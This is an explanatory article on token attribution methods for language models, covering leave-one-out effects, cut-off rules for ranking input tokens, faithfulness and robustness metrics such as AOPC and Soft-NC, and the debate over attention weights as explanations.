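# How token attribution methods separate pivotal from ancillary tokens in language models

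## What a token attribution score says

Token attribution methods explain a particular output of a language model by giving each input token a score for how much it contributed to that output. People use these scores, for example, to attach citations to generated statements or to check whether a model's explanation of its answer is faithful to what produced the answer. Many methods compute the scores partly from weights inside the network that measure how much one token feeds into another. Researchers define these weights in several ways, and the choice of definition can change how the input tokens rank.

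### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser may keep "Question" whole and split "Passage" into "Pass" and "age". Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}$, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token $x_T$. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*).

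In encoder models such as BERT, every position in the text can draw on every other. People mostly use them for tasks with one output per text, such as classification. In decoder-only models, such as the GPT and Llama families, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out that, as a result, an encoder classifier needs one set of attribution scores per text, while a decoder-only model needs a new set for every token it generates. Any score therefore refers to a target token, the output token whose prediction is being examined.

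### One layer, step by step

Both kinds of model are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. Each model first turns every token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and each layer then updates the vector at every position. We write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer.

1. An attention head computes an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for each position $j$ on which position $i$ may draw. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. A layer has many heads, each with its own weights.
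2. The head turns the vector at each position $j$ into a value vector $v_j$, the content that can pass from $j$ to other positions.
3. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. A matrix $W_O$, the output projection, converts the sum back into the format of $x_i$.
4. The layer adds the results of all heads to $x_i$ itself. This addition is the residual connection, and because of it the old vector carries through each layer alongside whatever attention brings in.
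5. A feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result in the same way.

Up to step 4 the update is

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(h)} W_O^{(h)},$$

leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that models apply at one or more points in the layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

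Only attention moves information between positions. Through one head, position $j$ contributes its transformed value vector, multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, to position $i$. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which uses token attribution to shorten prompts, starts from this product and then adjusts it for the residual connection and layer normalisation. A transition weight reduces such a contribution to a single number. The simplest choice is $\alpha_{ij}$ alone, but a large attention weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, so other definitions also measure the size of the vector.

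Above the first layer, the vector at position $j$ already mixes information from several tokens, so a weight from position $j$ is no longer a weight from token $j$. To assign weights to the input tokens, a method has to combine the weights of all the layers, and it may produce one transition weight per input token for the chosen target. The natural baseline is uniform weighting, which gives every token the same weight.

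### Removing one token

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a token attribution method as a function that returns one real number for each source, where a source may be a token, a sentence or any other part of the input. The number should reflect influence, and they explain influence by removal: a source influences the output if taking it away would substantially change what the model generates. For a single input token $x_i$ this yields the leave-one-out effect,

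$$\Delta_i = \log P(x_T \mid x_{<T}) - \log P(x_T \mid x_{<T} \text{ without } x_i).$$

Suppose a model gives the target "sail" a probability of 0.60 after "Wind tore her boat's", but only 0.15 when "boat" is removed. The effect of "boat" is $\log(0.60/0.15)$, or about 1.39. An effect of zero means that removing the token leaves the target's probability unchanged, and a negative effect means that the target would have been more likely without the token. The calculation is simple but slow. *AttriBoT* (2024), which develops faster approximations, describes it as requiring one run of the network for the full input and one more for each source, so scoring every token of a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,001 runs.

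"Without" also needs a definition, because deleting a token shifts everything after it. Pramanik and colleagues keep the position and fill it with a zero vector, an average vector or a special marker. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that generate text from left to right have no learned representation of "no information here", unlike models trained to fill in masked positions, and never learned to read zero vectors or padding tokens that way. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the model's unfamiliarity with the stand-in. Shilpika and colleagues avoid this problem by putting every token in the vocabulary in that position in turn and averaging the results, weighted by each token's probability given the rest of the prompt.

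Their experiments on eight small models also show how to interpret the sign and size of a score. In one prompt, which began with the word "Passage", the fragment "age" had a negative score for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model gave more probability to "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers replaced "age" with "entence", the prompt began with the non-word "Passentence", but the model's answer changed from muddled to coherent. A score near zero usually means that the rest of the prompt already implied the token, so few alternatives would have fit. In the older models gpt2 and gpt-neo, however, many alternatives would have fit in place of some of these tokens, which Shilpika and colleagues interpret as noise and a sign of poor training. A near-zero score alone therefore doesn't show whether a token repeats what the context implies or has no effect on the output.

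### Where to draw the line

"Pivotal" and "ancillary" have no agreed formal definition. Pramanik and colleagues use the pair once, when they write that equal transition weights end up "blurring pivotal versus ancillary tokens", and they define neither word. In practice a pivotal token is one that ranks above some cut-off and an ancillary token is one that ranks below it. The method supplies the ranking and a person picks the cut-off. (The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses "pivotal token" for a generated token that sharply changes the chance of a correct final answer, and *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies the sharp drops, but that is a different question from which inputs led to a given output.)

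Take five invented scores for the sailing example, scaled to sum to one: "boat" 0.42, "tore" 0.24, "Wind" 0.16, "'s" 0.11 and "her" 0.07.

| Cut-off rule | Pivotal tokens |
|---|---|
| Top 40 percent of the tokens | boat, tore |
| Smallest set that holds 80 percent of the total | boat, tore, Wind |
| Score of at least 0.5 | none |
| Bend in the sorted curve, here the largest drop | boat |

The ranking is the same under all four rules, but "tore" is pivotal under two and ancillary under the other two. The classification also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by the largest gives 1.00, 0.57, 0.38, 0.26 and 0.17, so both "boat" and "tore" are now above the threshold of 0.5.

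The HETA paper uses different score scales and cutoffs in different places. Its figures highlight words with scores of at least 0.5, and for the target "slice" these include "pizza", "cut" and "knife". Three such scores add up to at least 1.5, so the figures must use a different scale from the paper's alignment test, which normalises the total to one. Elsewhere it takes the top five tokens, discards the lowest 60 percent, or keeps the tokens that hold the top 40 percent of the total.

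Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so a fixed threshold such as 0.1 becomes stricter. One remedy is to tie the threshold to the number of sources. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) discards negative leave-one-out effects, converts the rest into shares, and counts a source as support if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of sources. In the example, the threshold is 0.20, and "boat" and "tore" meet it.

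The choice of cut-off can change which attribution method looks best. Kamp and colleagues compared six methods on DistilBERT, a small encoder model, trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. When they took the same number of top tokens from every method, the methods that perturb the input and the plain gradient method did best on most measures of agreement, both with other methods and with words that people had highlighted. This advantage disappeared when they set the number from each method's own scores, by counting the tokens that scored above both neighbours and above the sentence average. This rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for one method and 7.3 for another, while people had highlighted about four. Using a fixed number had apparently penalised methods that spread their scores more widely, at least on this model and task.

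Setting the number too high also distorts the results. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that it lets in unimportant tokens and artificially inflates agreement. Two lists that each cover most of a sentence are bound to overlap. In *ADAG* (2026), a system that writes descriptions of model components from highlighted tokens, a percentile rule led to better descriptions than a single threshold for the whole dataset. This result favors the percentile rule for writing such descriptions, but not necessarily for other uses.

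Attribution scores are more reliable for identifying the top few tokens than for ordering the rest. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the measured effects of editing tokens with scores from Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates gradients between a blank input and the real one. The match was weaker when the comparison included every token. The suspected cause is that most tokens have low scores, which noise affects more.

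### Two clues for one answer

The leave-one-out effect measures dependence on a token directly, but it can't settle which tokens are pivotal when a prompt contains redundant information. For example, a prompt might state in two separate sentences that Lena's boat is in Bergen, then ask where the boat is. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each sentence has an effect of zero because the answer stays correct when only that sentence is removed, although removing both would make the answer wrong.

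The opposite error occurs when the clues depend on each other. Suppose one clue is that the boat is at her brother's house and the other is that her brother lives in Bergen. Removing either clue ruins the answer, so each has an effect of 1. The effects sum to 2, even though the output can change by only 1.

An alternative is to remove clues at random many times and compare the average result with and without each clue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe methods that work roughly this way, fitting a linear model to random removals. If each clue stays in half the time, a duplicate clue scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, because without it the other copy is still there half the time. A clue that needs its partner scores $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. Duplicate clues no longer score zero, but the scores no longer show whether the clues duplicate or complete each other.

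Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repetition should not earn credit. They score each part of a prompt by the information it adds about the output once all the other parts are known. In their example, a walker asks the way to a café, person A says to turn left, person B repeats it, and the walker turns left. They write that the explanation should mainly credit A. But they also prove that two exact duplicates both score zero under their definition, so A loses its credit once B repeats the direction. Their score is reasonable for measuring what would be lost if one part alone were missing, but it is the wrong score for finding the evidence behind an answer that the prompt supports twice.

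How often this matters depends on the text. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured it for long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5 percent of the test questions to which their scheme applied had a required fact that also appeared, with the same value, outside the marked evidence. They then masked parts of the document for questions that a model had answered correctly. With a copy present, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 86 percent of its correct answers when they masked only the marked evidence, and 31 percent when they masked every known copy. Where the key value appeared in only one place, masking that place left about 16 percent. Across four models, between 41 and 56 percent of the correct answers survived masking the marked evidence but not masking every known copy. The gap is large in all four models, but the samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions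 per model, and the masks cover regions of a page, not tokens.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish masking one region, which tests whether that region is necessary, from masking every copy of a fact, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. The same distinction applies to tokens. Neither test shows which copy the model used, because any pattern of masking gives the same result whichever copy that was. Transition weights come from the computation on the intact prompt, so they might distinguish two copies. Leave-one-out effects cannot, so they cannot be the only standard for judging the weights' faithfulness, that is, how well they match what the output depends on.

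## How a ranking of tokens is tested

Most tests of faithfulness hide part of the input and measure how the prediction changes. This is the same operation as the leave-one-out effect, except that the tests hide many tokens at once, chosen by their attribution scores. If the scores are right, hiding high-scoring tokens should change the prediction a lot, and hiding low-scoring tokens should barely change it. Researchers also test whether the scores stay stable under changes that should not matter (robustness) and whether the top tokens match evidence marked by people or other models (alignment). A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

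### Masking the top and the bottom of the list

Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, measure the effect of masking in two ways. Let $x_i$ be one of $N$ test texts, $\hat y$ the model's prediction for it, and $\tilde x_i^{k}$ the same text with $k$ percent of its tokens masked. Then

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{k})\right], \qquad \text{LOdds}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{k})}{p(\hat y \mid x_i)}.$$

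AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The second measure is called log-odds, although it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, not of odds. Azarkhalili and colleagues compute both for $k = 10, 20, \dots, 90$ and average the results.

In the sailing example, the model gives "sail" a probability of 0.60 after "Wind tore her boat's". Suppose that masking the top 40 percent of the tokens, "boat" and "tore", lowers this to 0.06. The AOPC is then 0.54 and the log-odds value is $\log(0.06/0.60)$, or about −2.30. If masking the bottom 40 percent, "'s" and "her", lowers the probability only to 0.54, the AOPC is 0.06 and the log-odds value is about −0.11. A good ranking puts the tokens that most affect the prediction at the top, so masking them should give a high AOPC and a strongly negative log-odds value. Masking the bottom tokens should barely change the probability, so both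 values should be close to zero.

A method can do well when tokens are masked from the top of its ranking but poorly when they are masked from the bottom. Azarkhalili and colleagues compared sixteen methods on SST2, a set of short movie reviews that a classifier sorts into positive and negative. When they masked from the top, the gradient-based method CAT had an AOPC of 0.369, slightly better than the 0.348 of raw attention weights. When they masked from the bottom, CAT had the worst result of all sixteen, 0.247 against 0.184 for raw attention. CAT had evidently ranked some important tokens near the top and others near the bottom.

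AOPC and log-odds can disagree as well. On the same reviews, a method that uses the gradients of the attention weights had an AOPC of 0.354, close to that of raw attention, but its log-odds value was −0.313, against −0.973 for raw attention. A fall in probability from 0.06 to 0.006 changes log-odds as much as a fall from 0.60 to 0.06, but adds only 0.054 to AOPC. AOPC always lies between −1 and 1, but log-odds has no lower limit, so a few texts where the probability drops almost to zero can dominate its average.

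Both measures use only the order of the tokens, so two weightings that rank the five tokens alike get the same result, even if one gives "boat" 90 percent of the total and the other gives it 21 percent.

### Deleting tokens one after another

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define the measure for a single text and remove one more token at each step. If $r_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ tokens in the order of removal, then

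$$\text{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r_{1:i})\right],$$

where $N$ is now the number of tokens and $f$ the model's output. Removing the most relevant tokens first gives the score known as comprehensiveness, for which higher is better. Removing the least relevant first gives sufficiency, for which lower is better.

The simplest example is a model with four inputs, all equal to 1, and the output $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$. The correct attribution scores are the four coefficients. Removing the inputs one by one, from the largest coefficient to the smallest, produces cumulative drops in the output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, 0.75. In the opposite order the drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and their average, 0.50, is the sufficiency. For a second model with coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2,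 the correct scores give a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.35. Both attributions are perfect, yet the second looks much better because its model relies mostly on one input.

Real models differ in the same way. For short restaurant and shop reviews, Edin and colleagues tried removing the tokens in every possible order to find the best score any ranking could get. The average was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. They therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. An exact search has to try $N!$ orders, so they use an approximate search for longer texts.

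Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithfully explained, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within one model, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across five datasets. The score without rescaling is therefore usually enough to compare two transition weightings on the same model and texts.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply deletion to generated text. They replace the prompt's sentences one after another with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and record the probability of the original answer at each step. They report the area under the resulting curve, so a lower number is better here.

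Cumulative deletion handles repetition in a prompt better than the leave-one-out effect does, but not completely. For example, a prompt might have four sentences, where A and B both state that Lena's boat is in Bergen and the other two are filler. Even if the model drew only on A when given the full prompt, its answer stays the same until both A and B are deleted.

| Ranking, highest score first | Most relevant removed first (higher is better) | Least relevant removed first (lower is better) |
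|---|---|---|
| A, B, filler, filler | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A, filler, filler, B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| filler, filler, A, B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The ranking in the middle row is correct, with the copy that the model used at the top and the unused copy at the bottom. Yet when the most relevant sentences are removed first, it scores no better than the ranking that puts the filler on top. The two rankings score differently only when the least relevant sentences are removed first. A transition weighting that traced the answer to the right copy could therefore look bad in a most-relevant-first test, which is a good reason to report both orders. As before, neither order can show which copy the model used.

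### Masking in proportion to the score

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that removing whole tokens ignores the size of the scores. Two methods that pick the same top two tokens get the same result even if they score those tokens differently. Zhao and Aletras instead damage every token by an amount that depends on its score.

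Researchers can test sufficiency by keeping each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score $a_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, and setting the others to zero. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about nine tenths of its embedding. To test comprehensiveness, they keep each number with probability $1 - a_i$, so the same token loses about nine tenths.

Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ be the changes in the prediction under these two kinds of damage, and $D_0$ the change when the whole input is zero. The normalised scores are

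$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

Higher is better for both. In the original version, for classifiers, $D$ is the drop in the probability of the predicted label. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the scores to text generation and found that this drop no longer worked well. With a whole vocabulary to choose from, the probability of one particular token is so sensitive that the drop often came close to the token's entire original probability. They compare the full distributions over the vocabulary instead, using the Hellinger distance

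$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "sail" and "flag", with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for the full input. The probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55 when the model keeps the important parts of the input, 0.20 and 0.80 when it loses them, and 0.10 and 0.90 when the input is all zeros. The distances of these three distributions from the original are about 0.11, 0.30 and 0.39. Soft-NS is then $(0.39 - 0.11)/0.39$, or about 0.73, and Soft-NC is $0.30/0.39$, or about 0.75.

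With this distance, Soft-NS lies between 0 and 1. Soft-NC cannot be negative but can exceed 1, because a damaged input can change the prediction more than an empty one does. If removing the important parts lowered the probability of "sail" to 0.02, Soft-NC would be about 1.3.

Published values often fall outside these ranges because they are on another scale. Zhao and Shan divide each score by the score of random attributions and report the logarithm of that ratio, so zero means no better than random and a negative value means worse. If the logarithm is natural, a difference of 1 on this scale is a factor of about 2.7, and the average of 5.40 that their own method gets for Soft-NC on one dataset is a ratio of about 220. The ratio can become very large simply because the random score is close to zero. Pramanik and colleagues follow the same adaptation and presumably report logarithms too,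 since their tables include negative Soft-NC values, which a ratio of two distances cannot produce.

The soft scores have a more serious problem. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the average attribution score determines how much of the input is kept. The five scores in the sailing example add up to 1, so the sufficiency test keeps the equivalent of one token out of five. Dividing them all by the largest score preserves their order and proportions but raises their sum to about 2.4, so the test keeps more than twice as much. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the test would still keep the equivalent of only one token if the scores added up to 1.

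Huang and Chan measured the consequences on IMDb movie reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while four common gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. Random scores also had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than the 0.032 to 0.089 of six established methods, which means that Soft-NS is measuring something other than faithfulness.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a fixed value $\pi$ and all methods keep the same expected share of the input. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. With the correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency on both models tested. For comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two established methods on each model. Even for sufficiency, most methods beat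 random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the input.

Zhao and Aletras had compared the soft and hard versions differently, by counting how often each measure scored a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Across four classification datasets and five attribution methods, Soft-NC did so in 52.9 percent of cases and the hard version in 39.4 percent. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 and 34.9 percent. The soft versions are clearly better by this standard, but chance would give 50 percent. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since they count against the real attribution. The attributions may also be little better than random on these models. Either way, a small difference in one of these scores is weak evidence that one weighting is more faithful than another.

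### What the model does with a damaged prompt

All of these tests assume that the model processes a damaged prompt much like an intact one. As with the leave-one-out effect, part of any drop in probability may instead occur because text with gaps is unlike the model's training data. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a perturbed prompt may trigger unrelated behaviour such as a refusal, and that removing a single comma can change an answer. Their paper is about explanations that models write in words, but the objection applies equally to attribution scores.

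Soft masking only partly addresses the problem of unnatural inputs because, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, a partly erased embedding may still differ from anything in natural text. *ReAGent* computes its scores by replacing tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model, but its evaluation still uses soft masks.

The most thorough reply is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the measured effects of a chosen set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs those interventions produce. A model trained on masked contexts meets the second condition for masking. But this only helps people who train their own models. For a standard Llama or GPT model, the tests described above do not meet the second condition.

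There is also a case for unnatural inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of attribution, distinguishes between setting a feature to a baseline value regardless of the other features and filling it in with values that are likely given the others. The two approaches measure different things and agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. The survey reports that some statisticians favour the fixed baseline because it separates cause from association, while others reject it because it tests the model on inputs that never occur. A comparison of attribution methods should therefore at least use one kind of masking throughout and name it.

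Comparing methods on the same model removes some of the distortion, because every method is tested with the same kind of damage to the input. Some distortion remains because different methods select different tokens for removal, and removing a verb may disrupt the model's output more than removing an adjective.

A small drop in probability is also hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one is removed. If a model would have guessed the answer without its top-ranked tokens, those tokens may have had little influence. They may also have had influence in the intact prompt, with the model relying on prior knowledge only once they were missing. The masking test can't separate these cases, just as it can't separate two copies of a fact.

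Huang and Chan describe a variant that gets closer to what transition weights measure. Normally the model recomputes its attention weights for the damaged prompt, so it can attend to a second copy when the first disappears. The variant freezes the attention weights at their values from the original run, so only the content they carry changes. If the model had attended only to copy A, damaging A should then have a large effect and damaging B should have little. However, this puts the network in an even less natural state, because its attention weights belong to a different input.

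Some critics also regard masking tests as attribution methods themselves. Edin and colleagues list the common objection that such a test may measure how similar a method is to masking rather than how faithful it is. Their own search procedure ranks tokens without any attribution method, by directly finding the order of removal with the highest possible AOPC. A method that masks tokens to compute its scores has an advantage in a test that masks tokens in the same way. Using different replacements for scoring and testing would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it.

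### Stability under changes that should not matter

Pramanik and colleagues measure robustness in three ways. For noise sensitivity, they add random Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, compute the attribution scores several times, and take the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each token's score. The result is the average over all $T$ tokens,

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sigma_i,$$

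and lower is better. If the five tokens have standard deviations of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sensitivity is 0.02.

Noise sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten raises a sensitivity of 0.02 to 0.20, although the ranking is as stable as before. Sensitivity also depends on the length of the text. Scores that sum to one average 0.2 over five tokens and 0.002 over 500, so their standard deviations tend to shrink as the text grows. Comparing methods by noise sensitivity only makes sense if their scores are on the same scale and they are tested on the same texts.

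The second measure compares a sentence in the active voice with its passive version. "The wind tore the sail" becomes "The sail was torn by the wind", and the researchers match up the corresponding tokens and calculate the Spearman correlation between their two rankings. Without ties this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a token's two ranks and $n$ the number of matched tokens. If five tokens keep their ranks except that the top two trade places, the sum of squares is 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Because it uses only ranks, rescaling the scores has no effect on it. It does ignore words without a counterpart, such as "was" and "by", and it gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top.

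For the third measure, Pramanik and colleagues vary the decoding settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. They try 54 combinations of temperature, two limits on the choice of tokens, and a repetition penalty. They then report the largest relative change in Soft-NC, Soft-NS and their own alignment score. On Llama-3.1-70B, this was below 1 percent for HETA and between 2.1 and 3.4 percent for the other methods.

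It is unclear what varying the decoding settings measures. These settings take effect after the network has computed its output, so for a fixed prompt and target token they do not change the network's probabilities, gradients or attention weights. The attribution scores should change only if the settings lead to a different generated text, and then there is a different prediction to explain. A small change in the results shows that a method's average quality is similar across such texts, but it is little evidence about whether the explanation of any one prediction is stable.

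A weighting can be robust without using the model. Giving every token the same score yields a noise sensitivity of zero, although the Spearman correlation is undefined because all ranks are tied. Ranking words by length gives a perfect correlation between the active and passive sentences above, because "tore" and "torn" are equally long. Robustness therefore counts in favour of a weighting only when it is compared with others that do about as well on faithfulness.

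An unstable attribution can still be faithful, because noise or rephrasing may change how the model arrives at its answer. Zhao and Aletras note earlier warnings against assuming that faithful methods give similar explanations for similar inputs, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that prompts that look nearly identical to people can lead a language model to different predictions. Putting a sentence in the passive also changes its word order, which in a decoder-only model determines which words can draw on which. A fairer test would at least leave out cases where the prediction changed.

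### Agreement with marked evidence

Alignment tests need a set of tokens that someone has marked as the evidence for an answer. If $A$ is the set of top-scored tokens and $B$ the marked set, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

F1 ranges from 0, when the selected and marked tokens don't overlap, to 1, when the two sets are identical. If a method selects five tokens and three of them are among the four marked tokens, F1 is $6/9$, or about 0.67. The cut-off limits the score, because a method that must select five tokens when only two are marked can reach at most $4/7$, or about 0.57, even if it ranks those two first.

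Pramanik and colleagues also introduce Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), which needs no cut-off if one sums over all the marked tokens. It applies to prompts that combine a passage containing the answer with an unrelated distractor passage. After scaling the scores so that they sum to one,

$$\text{DSA} = E - D,$$

where $E$ is the total score of the marked evidence and $D$ the total score of the distractor. If the evidence receives 0.5 and the distractor 0.3, DSA is 0.2. The remaining 0.2 lies on other tokens, such as those of the question.

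If scores are non-negative, DSA must lie between −1 and 1. $E$ and $D$ are then non-negative and sum to at most 1, so $E - D$ ranges from −1, when all the mass is on the distractor, to 1, when it is all on the evidence. Averaging over many texts doesn't change these limits. HETA's scores are non-negative, but its published DSA values run from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must be on a different scale from the one in the definition. The limits don't hold for methods with negative scores. For example, scores of 3 on the evidence and −2 on the distractor also sum to 1, but give a DSA of 5.

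The natural baseline for DSA is the value that equal scores for all tokens would give on the same texts, which need not be zero. Suppose a prompt of 100 tokens has 10 marked tokens, 60 in the distractor and 30 others. Equal scores give $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$ because the distractor is long. If the evidence always comes after the distractor, as it does in the HETA paper's prompts, a method that merely gives later tokens higher scores will also get a high DSA.

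A deeper problem is that a ranking can agree with annotators without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is or how closely it matches human reasoning. Annotators mark the tokens that justify the right answer. If the model reached that answer by a shortcut, or from facts it learned in training, a faithful attribution would disagree with them. Annotators also disagree with each other, especially on tasks such as recognising hate speech, so a single set of marked tokens may not be the only valid one.

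The two standards can disagree, as Walker and Ewetz found when they measured both deletion and coverage for attribution methods on arithmetic word problems. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. On Qwen 3 8B, Integrated Gradients had a coverage of 0.58 and a deletion area of 0.204, where a lower area is better. *ReAGent*'s scores, combined with Walker and Ewetz's technique for tracing influence through the generated text, had a coverage of 0.44 and a deletion area of 0.149. Integrated Gradients therefore matched the relevant sentences more closely but was less faithful by the deletion test. Part of this disagreement may come from the coverage measure, which lowers a method's score for correctly showing that the model relied mainly on one relevant sentence.

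Marked evidence can still help test faithfulness if the prompts are built for it. When only one passage contains the answer and the model cannot know it otherwise, a correct answer must depend on that passage, and a high score for an unrelated passage is probably a mistake. Many benchmark questions do not meet this condition. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of a question about where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which a language model can answer without a passage. Asking each question again without the passage would show which ones the model can answer from memory. For the remaining questions, agreement with the marked tokens is evidence that the weighting reflects what the answer depends on.

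## Weights between tokens within one layer

The simplest transition weight is the attention weight itself. To compute it, a head turns the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$ and the vector at each position $j$ into a key $k_j$, then compares the two:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over all positions on which $i$ may draw. People usually average the result over the heads of the layer. The value vector $v_j$ appears nowhere in this formula, so a large weight doesn't guarantee that much content passes.

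### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two papers in 2019 disagreed about whether these weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and leave-one-out effects, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. They concluded that readers should not treat the weights as the reason for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so a second set of weights does not refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, without training a model that would produce them. Both papers mainly examined recurrent networks with one layer of attention, which are simpler than transformers.

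*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) describes the conclusions of this literature as contradictory, and the evidence on transformers is also mixed. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which changing BERT's large attention weights on separator tokens did not affect its predictions of masked words. But raw attention performed nearly as well as the gradient-based method CAT when Azarkhalili and colleagues masked each method's top-ranked tokens in movie reviews.

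Gradients are also a questionable standard for judging attention, because either could be wrong when the two disagree. If an output is a sum of terms $k \cdot a$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $k$, whatever the size of $a$. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a plain gradient therefore leaves out the size of the input, just as an attention weight leaves out the size of the value vector.

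The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", but the formula settles one part of it by showing that the attention weight is only one of the factors that determine what one position passes to another. Attention weights should rank tokens well when the tokens' value vectors have similar lengths and directions, and badly when those vectors differ.

### Attention times the length of the value vector

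The first fix is to account for the vector that each attention weight multiplies, as well as the weight itself. Kobayashi and colleagues combine the value transformation and the output projection into one function, $f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O$, and measure token $j$'s contribution to token $i$ by the length (norm) of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. For a layer with several heads, they add the weighted vectors for token $j$ across heads before measuring the length.

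Suppose one head divides its attention between a comma, a noun and a verb:

| Token | Attention | Length of transformed value | Product | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| noun | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| verb | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Raw attention ranks the comma as the most important token and the verb as the least important. The new weight ranks the noun first by a wide margin and the comma last.

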